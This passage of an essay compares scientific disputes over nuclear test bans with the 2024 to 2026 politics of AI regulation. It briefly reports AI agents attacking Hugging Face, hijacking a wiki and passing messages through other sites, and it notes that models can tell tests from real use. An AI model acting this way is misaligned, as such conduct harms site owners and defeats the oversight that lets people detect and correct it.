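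Carter gave ground after the meeting. *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC*, drafted by his national security adviser, Brzezinski, shortened the treaty to three years. Under it, Carter would also tell the Senate that he intended to resume testing afterwards unless studies showed it was unnecessary. This was the reversed burden of proof that Brown had described. Carter wrote "ok" on the draft. But he had retreated from a permanent ban before he met Agnew and Batzel, and he still refused kiloton tests afterwards. The directive allowed only experiments with a yield below a hundred pounds of explosive.

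The laboratories warned less strongly against a test ban in private than in public. Schlesinger (1978), in *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger*, passed on the laboratory directors' comments in July. He thought a serious defect in a critical weapon was unlikely and that a three-year ban would do only limited harm to safety and reliability. He was more concerned that good designers would leave.

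The concessions also drew criticism from India, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. In June 1978 its prime minister, Morarji Desai, was ready to join a five-year ban that treated all countries alike. When newspapers reported that Carter might allow kiloton tests and settle for three years, Desai wrote that this would be "yet another Threshold Treaty", referring to the 1974 agreement that let the United States and the Soviet Union test up to 150 kilotons.

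Carter's political advisers worried about another treaty, SALT II, which would limit long-range missiles and bombers. One of them warned that sending the Senate a test ban first, with "divided voices in your administration", would make Carter look unable to control his own government. Carter decided in July that SALT II had to come first. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010) found that in September he was still inclined to conclude a three-year test ban at the same time as SALT II. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended any chance of either treaty passing the Senate. Herbert York, another former Livermore director, who was by then negotiating the test ban for Carter, recalled that "all was lost" after the invasion.

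Agnew therefore overstated his influence. He and Batzel helped to weaken the treaty and made a hard Senate fight more likely, but they did not talk Carter out of wanting a treaty.

### The answer from Los Alamos veterans

On August 15, 1978, three men with long experience at Los Alamos wrote to Carter to contradict the directors. Norris Bradbury had run the laboratory for 25 years, Carson Mark had headed its theoretical division for 26, and Richard Garwin had been a consultant there since 1950. Bethe endorsed their letter. The FAS Public Interest Report printed it in full in an issue headed *Sunset Law on Federal Employees*.

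They wrote that technicians had always checked the stockpile mainly by taking weapons apart and by firing them with inert material in place of the plutonium and uranium. Hardly any fault found this way had needed a nuclear test to resolve. Engineers could rebuild the weapon exactly as before or, after expert review, make a small change such as a new protective coating. If neither worked, they could substitute an older design that had passed its tests.

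Bradbury, Mark and Garwin also explained in the letter why competent people disagreed. They asked whether the laboratories could maintain a stockpile without trying to improve it. The laboratories' normal work was to make weapons lighter, cheaper or safer. Repeated changes without tests would make performance uncertain, so the remedy was to stop making them. Some officials feared that new health rules would forbid old materials such as beryllium and asbestos, so that nobody could rebuild a weapon exactly. The three replied that the few workers involved could wear sealed suits with their own air supply.

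Kerr told the FAS newsletter that no weapon in the stockpile had deteriorated so much that it would not work, though corrosion might eventually reduce reliability. His main worry was human fallibility. He said the laboratories, under pressure, might put new designs or badly reasoned changes into the stockpile. This fear is reasonable for any large organization, but it supports the letter's advice to leave proven designs alone at least as well as it supports testing. Kerr succeeded Agnew as director of Los Alamos the next year.

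### Two reports from Livermore

The letter relied heavily on its signers' authority, since most of the record was secret. In March 1987 five members of the House and Senator Edward Kennedy asked Batzel to let Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, examine that record. Batzel agreed, and had George Miller, who directed the laboratory's weapons work, prepare a separate report. Both men's reports appeared in October.

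In *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987), Kidder examined the 14 designs since 1958 whose problems the laboratories most often cited. He concluded that those problems had little if any relevance to the reliability of the 1987 stockpile. He judged that the existing weapons deserved a high degree of confidence and were robust enough that rebuilt copies would not need test explosions either. He wanted the Energy Department to prepare for a ban by securing supplies of the necessary materials.

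Miller, Brown and Alonso drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. A third of the designs deployed since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and in three quarters of those cases a nuclear test had revealed the problem. Critics said the laboratories had deployed weapons without testing them thoroughly. Miller and colleagues replied that no weapon is thoroughly tested, because testing at every temperature, age and flight condition is impractical.

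Their best evidence concerned two fairly recent warheads, the rebuilt W68 for the Poseidon submarine missile and the W84 for a cruise missile. When the laboratory tested production models of each, the yields were lower than experienced designers had predicted from the specifications, and the designers still could not explain why. The scientists argued that if experts could not explain weapons they had recently designed, people without test experience would do worse with copies of old ones. They added that exact copies are impossible because suppliers close, materials vary between batches, and factory workers fill gaps in the instructions with knowledge they never write down.

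That is a serious objection to Bradbury's first remedy. But a weapon that yields less than predicted still explodes, and to deter attack, a country needs its enemies to think that most of its weapons would work, not that each would give its exact designed yield. Miller and colleagues also conceded that designers had fixed most stockpile problems without a nuclear test. Both reports expressed high confidence in the stockpile of the day, but they differed over how long that confidence could last once the people who had earned it were gone. In 1987 nobody could check which report was right, because the United States was still testing.

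### How Clinton chose zero

In 1992, with the Soviet Union gone, Congress halted nuclear testing for nine months and set strict limits on any later tests. The United States conducted its last test on September 23 of that year. President Bill Clinton extended the halt in 1993 and ordered the laboratories to develop a way of maintaining weapons without tests, called stockpile stewardship.

Stewardship replaces nuclear test explosions with many partial substitutes. Technicians dismantle a few warheads of each type every year to look for signs of aging. At Los Alamos, X-ray machines photograph mock primaries as they implode, and in tunnels in Nevada scientists use high explosive to shock small amounts of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The giant lasers of Livermore's National Ignition Facility squeeze hydrogen until it fuses. Designers use the results to correct computer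 simulations, which they also check against data from the country's 1,054 past tests.

By 1995 the remaining question was whether a treaty should allow very small tests. The Pentagon wanted to allow tests with yields of up to 500 tons, enough to see whether boosting had begun. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, led a study of the issue by JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government on secret technical problems. Garwin took part, as did veteran designers and engineers from all three weapons laboratories, including Seymour Sack of Livermore. Their participation made the study harder to dismiss than the 1978 letter, whose signers had all been on record in favor of a ban.

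JASON reported high confidence in the weapons the country planned to keep. It saw little point in allowing 500-ton tests for only a few years, because most of their value would come from continuing them indefinitely. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power*, a critique of Clinton's decision, stressed JASON's qualifications that continued tests below a kiloton could add to long-term confidence and that an unforeseen problem might force the country to leave the treaty. The foundation also complained that Drell had supported testing as recently as 1992. One likely reason for the change is that his earlier advice concerned making weapons safer against accidents, and the services had since retired many of the older types.

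JASON's findings had made a limit of zero technically defensible, and The Independent reported that they seemed to have decided months of fierce debate in the US defense establishment. The talks in Geneva also pushed Clinton toward zero, because it was the only limit that other countries were likely to accept. Every country there had to agree to the treaty, and France had said the day before that it would accept a ban on explosions of any size. The White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995) gives the administration's view that a treaty allowing 500-ton tests had very remote prospects.

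The Pentagon's concern was narrower than the public argument suggested. It wanted its 500 tons only in case engineers had to rebuild an essential weapon from scratch before the stewardship program was complete, in about ten years. All the agencies agreed that no tests would be necessary after that. In response, Clinton promised that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test if his secretaries of defense and energy, advised by the laboratory directors and others, could no longer certify a critical weapon. In Clinton (1995), *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, he cited the directors' assurance that stewardship could maintain the nuclear deterrent without testing.

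Like the chiefs in 1963, the laboratories consented in exchange for a well-funded program. They also gained a formal role, which Teller never had, in an annual review of whether the country needed to test. Kidder thought the government had given them too much. In a 1997 *Nature* article, listed in FAS's *Reports by Ray Kidder*, he found serious flaws in the stewardship plans and again preferred to rebuild proven weapons.

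### The Senate vote of 1999

Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings until the Senate dealt with two other agreements he wanted to defeat. In 1999 Democrats publicly demanded action on the treaty. Senator Jon Kyl had spent months quietly recruiting Republicans to oppose it, and at the end of September the Republican leader, Trent Lott, offered a vote within two weeks. The Democrats accepted before they realized how many votes they lacked.

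The three laboratory directors testified on October 7. John Browne of Los Alamos and Bruce Tarter of Livermore thought stewardship had a very good chance of success if Congress kept funding it, but neither would guarantee it. Paul Robinson of Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, told the senators that giving up tests meant accepting uncertainty. Burr calls the laboratories' support lukewarm at best.

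The testimony was an honest account of a program only a few years old. The next day the directors issued a joint statement expressing confidence in the program if it was fully supported. Supporters of the treaty quoted that statement, while opponents quoted the directors' refusal to guarantee anything. John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, treated the disagreement among experts as a reason to vote no. Almost no treaty on a technical subject could pass by that standard, since careful scientists seldom offer certainty about the next twenty years. But a senator who thought the deterrent had kept the peace could reasonably ask for more than a good chance that the program would succeed.

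On October 13 the treaty received 48 of the 67 votes it needed, with 51 against and one senator voting "present". Only four Republicans voted for it, and no Democrat voted against it.

The directors had told every senator the same thing, so their testimony cannot explain why the vote split so neatly by party. Teller had testified with far more conviction in 1963, yet 25 of the 33 Republicans voted for the partial ban. The military's advice had also shifted in the treaty's favor. The Joint Chiefs supported it, as did General Jones, who had argued against Carter's version. Schlesinger and five other former defense secretaries opposed it, mainly over reliability.

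Sixty-two senators, including many Republicans, signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, but a few committed opponents would not agree. The speed mattered because the treaty's supporters had not held long public hearings or struck a bargain like Kennedy's. Few Republicans had much reason to help Clinton a year after the House had impeached him. Party loyalty and distrust of arms control had largely settled their vote, and the experts' doubts gave them a respectable reason for it.

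### The position in 2026

The government soon had a National Academies committee review the three main technical concerns from the 1999 debate. The first was whether the country could keep confidence in its weapons without tests. The committee concluded in 2002 that the country could, if it paid for the work. Its members included Sack, according to the Acronym Institute, which published the summary. The National Research Council's 2012 review found the technical position better than the earlier committee had expected.

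The directors have carried out the annual review for about three decades, and it has never led a president to order a test. Miller and colleagues' forecast of a rapid loss of skill therefore looks too pessimistic, although they made it before the government spent tens of billions of dollars to prevent that loss. Part of their argument still applies. Nearly all the designers with test experience have retired, and in 2024 Los Alamos completed its first new plutonium core for the stockpile under a program to replace aging ones. Later cores will go into warheads that nobody plans to explode, so designers without test experience will have to judge whether small differences from the originals matter.

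Reliability became a political argument for testing again in 2024, when Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Donald Trump, called for tests in the real world as well as in computer models. Trump gave a different reason on October 30, 2025, when he announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programs. The Energy Department, not the Pentagon, conducts nuclear tests. Three days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. President Vladimir Putin told Russian officials to draw up proposals for possible test preparations. Russia had already withdrawn its ratification of the treaty in 2023.

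The order has not led to any announced nuclear explosion. The last test any government has acknowledged was North Korea's, in September 2017. American officials say China secretly carried out a small test in June 2020, which China denies. The treaty organization's instruments recorded two tremors on the day of the alleged test, but they were too weak for its analysts to tell what caused them.

The treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification. But governments act as if testing needs an excuse. Trump justified his order by accusing others of testing first, and China denies the accusation instead of defending a right to test. Finnemore and Sikkink would count both as signs that a norm exists.

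Some of the strongest arguments against resuming nuclear tests now come from former weapons laboratory staff. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, argues that the United States would lose more than it gained, because a new round of tests would help rivals catch up. China has announced only about 45 tests, so its designers would learn more from each new test than American designers would. Rabi made much the same argument to Eisenhower in 1957.

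## How governments have handled the split over AI

In 2024, California lawmakers became the first who had to choose between the two camps of AI researchers. The governor vetoed the bill that the skeptics opposed, then asked one of the skeptics for advice. In Washington two years later, the officials who rejected a slowdown said little about scientists. The most prominent people asking for a slowdown ran the AI companies that it would affect.

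### California's first attempt

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill known as SB 1047. Its final version covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ calculations, about five times what outside researchers estimate for GPT-4. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from causes such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

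Hinton and Bengio signed a letter that called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation", along with the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would hurt universities and open-source developers, because the maker of a model might be liable for what other people did with it. Ng argued that governments should regulate uses of AI instead of the technology. He compared a model to a motor, whose maker cannot know whether a customer will put it in a blender or a guided bomb. LeCun also warned that liability would stop companies from releasing open models.

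Li and Ng argued mainly about the bill's side effects, and someone could accept both arguments and still fear extinction as much as Hinton does. Amendments to the bill had addressed part of their complaint. The shutdown rule covered only copies the developer still controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying an open model took over responsibility for it.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, Musk supported it, and more than a hundred employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in its favor. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed it and appealed to a skeptic's eminence, citing Li, whom she described as California's top AI academic.

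Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom said in September that he could not "solve for everything" and wanted to separate demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones. He vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting in his veto message that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of their use, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This is close to Ng's argument. But Newsom named no scientist and did not call the warnings false, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, that is also a reason for a broader law.

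### Li's report and the second bill

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help the state design better rules, with Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Li had been the bill's best-known academic critic, and Newsom appointed none of the three scientists who had written in its favor, so he could have expected a report that justified his veto.

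*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, finished in June 2025, was more sympathetic to the warnings. In its March draft, the group wrote that it was uncertain whether people who speculate about the most extreme risks are right, but that inaction would be extremely harmful if they are. It added that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. The comparison makes the AI warning look better supported than it is, since physicists had measured chain reactions before they built a bomb, and nobody has measured anything comparable for superintelligence.

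The group recommended that companies disclose how they test their models, let outsiders evaluate them, report accidents and protect employees who raise concerns. A skeptic and a pessimist could both support this, because disclosure would produce evidence about which of them was right. Wiener put much of the group's advice into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto.

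| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, law since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Models above 10²⁶ calculations; the main duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment |
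| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to about $100 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. The $1 million penalty under SB 53 is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the companies it mainly covers. SB 53 requires companies to address catastrophic risks, including the pessimists' central fear that a model will escape its developer's control. But it drops the power to stop a release because of that risk.

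### A report that keeps the disagreement

Eisenhower told his two groups of physicists to meet and agree on a common view. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 instead asked Bengio to chair an account of the evidence. His *International AI Safety Report* first appeared in full in January 2025, with contributions from about a hundred experts and an advisory panel nominated by about 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The senior advisers included Hinton and Russell, and also Narayanan, who expects AI to change the world slowly, but not LeCun.

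Bengio and his co-authors describe the range of opinion where experts disagree. In the first edition, they write that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some think it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio is not neutral on this question, but a reader who didn't know his views would have trouble guessing them from that passage.

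The second edition, published in February 2026, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In its assessment, the systems of the time could not cause this but were improving at some of the necessary skills, such as working for long periods without help. It also reports that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, which weakens safety tests because a model may behave well only when it detects one. The edition was completed five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it does not cover that attack.

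An official can learn from Bengio's report what the experts disagree about, but not how many hold each view or whose judgment has been best. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that regulate too early may make useless or harmful rules, but those that wait for proof may act too late. The Bethe group left Eisenhower in much the same position in 1958, with an agreed account of the facts and no agreement about what to do. Bengio's report did not bind any government to act. The United States backed the first edition, but Bengio confirmed to *Time* that it did not back the second.

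### Company staff ask for brakes

In June 2026 President Trump issued an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described this as a sharp change of course.

On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and others signed later. They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signers wanted governments to have the means to slow AI development if it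 advanced faster than its developers could manage, but they did not ask for a slowdown yet.

More evidence of agents escaping control emerged over the summer. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki for two months. In September, six research groups said the agents had used at least ten other sites to pass messages.

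That same week, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly backed his warning that AI could kill everyone.

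Politicians reacted to the two researchers within days. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, as saying Washington needed to wake up. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of the House.

On September 12 Amodei said that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match him, and Musk agreed, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

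### Trump's reasons

Trump had already answered Coxon. On September 10 he told a reporter that he had no concerns about AI causing extinction. He said he worried about losing to China, and estimated the American lead at about a year. In Ireland three days later he said "we can put guardrails" but that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. On September 14 he called the fears a hoax. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump grouped them with the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. That day he also telephoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over."

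David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI czar, gave a different reason. He and others in Silicon Valley saw the alarm as the leading companies trying to secure rules that suited them. If OpenAI and Anthropic thought AI was moving too fast, he argued, they could slow themselves down. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson repeated the argument. Johnson also said he would recall the House to vote "if we had the solution", but warned against writing rules for something Congress did not yet understand.

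In their reported remarks that week, the three men talked about China, investment and the motives of the people giving the warnings. None of them cited LeCun, Jordan or any other skeptical scientist. Those who wanted action did name the experts who had persuaded them. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development".

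The skeptics may still have influenced Trump indirectly. Three years before Sacks, Ng accused large companies of using fear to win favorable laws, and a president can more easily call a warning a hoax when some of the field's leaders also reject it. But the record contains no evidence that Trump consulted them, and LeCun's best-known defense of rapid development that autumn, in Seoul, came a month after Trump had decided.

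Trump's argument that "whoever wins AI wins" depends on the scientists' conclusion about AI risk, because it holds only if the winner can control what it builds. Truman could decide on the hydrogen bomb by asking whether the Russians could build one, since an American bomb would not turn on the Americans who made it. Trump applied the same reasoning to AI, which Hinton and Bengio fear could turn on its makers.

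Trump and Sacks also disagreed about how regulation would affect the executives' companies. Trump asked why the executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies, while Sacks thought the regulations would make those companies richer. Both views led to the same policy, so the two men didn't have to resolve the disagreement.

### The antitrust waiver

Amodei had a legal reason to ask for a waiver. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks a lot like an agreement to produce less.

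By September 20 four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that they conspired to slow AI. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) found that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

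The companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Trump administration officials dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Sacks agreed and told the companies to stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rather discipline AI companies through product liability than make them seek approval for their models.

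Sacks had a point about what the companies could do alone, since no law stops Anthropic from testing a model for longer or spending more on safety. But a company that slows down while its rivals continue gives up its position and may barely delay the dangerous system, so its refusal to go first doesn't prove that it is bluffing. Liability also has a gap, because a company cannot pay damages larger than its assets and nobody could sue after an extinction.

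The breadth of the exemption is a fair reason for suspicion. Officials could have offered a narrow one that covered shared safety tests and a supervised pause, but not prices or customers. The companies' response would have given some evidence of what they wanted.

### From "hoax" to accord

Trump's staff were divided. Before Coxon resigned, Curi (2026) described the split in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reports that senior officials had met almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails. *The Wall Street Journal* described two camps among the president's aides, one of which favored more regulation, and reported that Huang and Zuckerberg were lobbying against it.

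In late September Trump still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, noted that even China's leader, Xi Jinping, sounded more concerned. On September 29, Trump signed an accord with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. He had just met executives including Musk, Amodei, Huang, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Unlike Eisenhower, who had heard rival groups of scientists, Trump heard rival groups of businessmen, though Amodei also has a doctorate in physics and years of AI research behind him.

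*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, but its signers wanted it seen as "morally binding," as the title of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* shows. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

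Amodei had asked for outside evaluators and a slowdown. The president agreed to a form of outside audit but not to a slowdown, an example of what Bloomfield calls creative resistance. On December 3 the companies and the administration's task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still calls nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

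Auditors whom the companies choose and pay may be reluctant to lose a client. The government has its own experts at a Commerce Department center called CAISSI, but according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), officials there had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Eisenhower's science committee also answered to the White House, and that gave its members influence. The arrangement is more dangerous when the president has already called the risk a hoax, because the center's staff would have to tell him he was wrong.

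### Congress

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, are two of the senators pressing hardest for an AI law. They heard the warning early, in July 2023, when Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified before a Judiciary subcommittee. In September 2026 they were urging their leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

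Senator Bernie Sanders also chose the experts for a private briefing he arranged for senators of both parties on September 16. He scheduled Hinton; Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. He scheduled nobody from the large AI companies, which made the briefing harder to dismiss as lobbying. But he also scheduled none of the leading skeptics, so the senators, like Eisenhower when he met Teller and Lawrence, could not watch the two sides question each other.

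Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the most drastic bill earlier that month. It would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a bill requiring an AI "kill switch". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on the Kennedy, Hawley or Sanders bills.

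Senate Republican leader John Thune and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar pursued a narrower plan that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. OpenAI favored the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

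President Trump's opposition and a lack of time also hindered agreement in Congress. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that lawmakers had almost no time left before the November elections. By the end of September, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, published her own principles, which included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

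The bills became more detailed after Democrats won back Congress in November. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer and Jacobs, Democrats; Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block releases, and limit how fast capabilities grow |
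| MONITOR Act | Schiff, Democrat | Independent organizations | License each advanced model before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan, Democrat | Independent organizations | Block dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for, because the regulator could cap the growth of a model's abilities or of the resources used to build it. The regulator could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. Most of the act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws such as SB 53.

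Casar has also narrowed his aim. In November he said that banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Any of these measures would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, which means 67 senators if all vote. In early December Sanders was still calling for a ban, and Congress had passed none of the bills.

### Insiders for limits, outsiders against

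In 1957 the men who ran the weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing, and many of the scientists who argued for a halt worked at universities. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI want a slowdown, and LeCun, Jordan, Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt the case for one, work outside the leading AI companies. But Hinton and Bengio, on the side of a slowdown, are also outsiders, and Zuckerberg, on the other side, runs one of the companies building advanced models. The pattern is also recent, since OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 in 2024.

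One explanation is that insiders know more, because they work with models before release and can see how much of the research AI already does. They could also lose sales from a slowdown, and people usually believe those who speak against their own interest. Norris Bradbury's support for the 1963 treaty carried weight partly because he ran Los Alamos.

But insiders know more about the current model than about future ones. Whether a future model could escape control and kill everyone depends on forecasts that no company can check in its own data. People may also choose to work at a company like Anthropic because they fear superintelligence, so agreement among its staff is weaker evidence than it looks.

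The other explanation is commercial. Rabi told Eisenhower that a halt to testing would preserve the American lead, and a leading AI company could reason the same way about its rivals. Licenses and audits cost a small company a larger share of its income, and an antitrust exemption would let the leading companies agree on a pace that suited them. Commercial interest could explain why executives ask for rules, but it is a weaker explanation for why Coxon quit or why Amodei promised to let outside evaluators see his company's internal work.

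The companies' record on bills is more informative than their motives. OpenAI fought SB 1047 and later backed the Senate talks that critics considered too soft. Both positions fit the commercial explanation fairly well. Anthropic gave SB 1047 cautious support and endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, so it has backed rules that put some burden on it, though SB 53 mostly required what it was already doing. The SAFE AI Act is a binding version of the slowdown both companies requested. How they lobby on it will be better evidence of what they want than their statements in September.

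### Choosing what to limit

On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which was Pachocki's idea. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word in a text. If it gives the words that actually come next probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₙ*, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*). A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because companies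 can calculate it precisely without agreeing on what intelligence is.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model learns tasks by trial and error. A company could then make a model much better at hacking, for example, without reaching the perplexity level that would trigger a review.

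The seismic limit that American and Soviet negotiators nearly adopted in 1960 had a similar flaw, because it would have allowed much larger tests in Nevada than at the main Soviet site. Seismologists corrected their formulas by recording more explosions. AI companies could do something similar by comparing perplexity with what their models can do, if they share the results. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures with his reply and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

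## How the public judges a split among experts

Few voters will ever calculate a model's perplexity or the magnitude of an explosion, and they cannot order the experts to do a joint study, as Eisenhower could. When two eminent scientists contradict each other, most people can only judge the scientists, using indirect signs such as prizes, motives and the opinions of colleagues. These signs help least when both sides have them, as in the disputes over nuclear tests and AI.

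### Five signs of who is right

When experts disagree, the public faces what philosophers call the novice/expert problem. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether people can have good reason to trust one expert over another while remaining novices themselves. He lists five kinds of evidence they might use: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and past records, and how many other experts agree with each.

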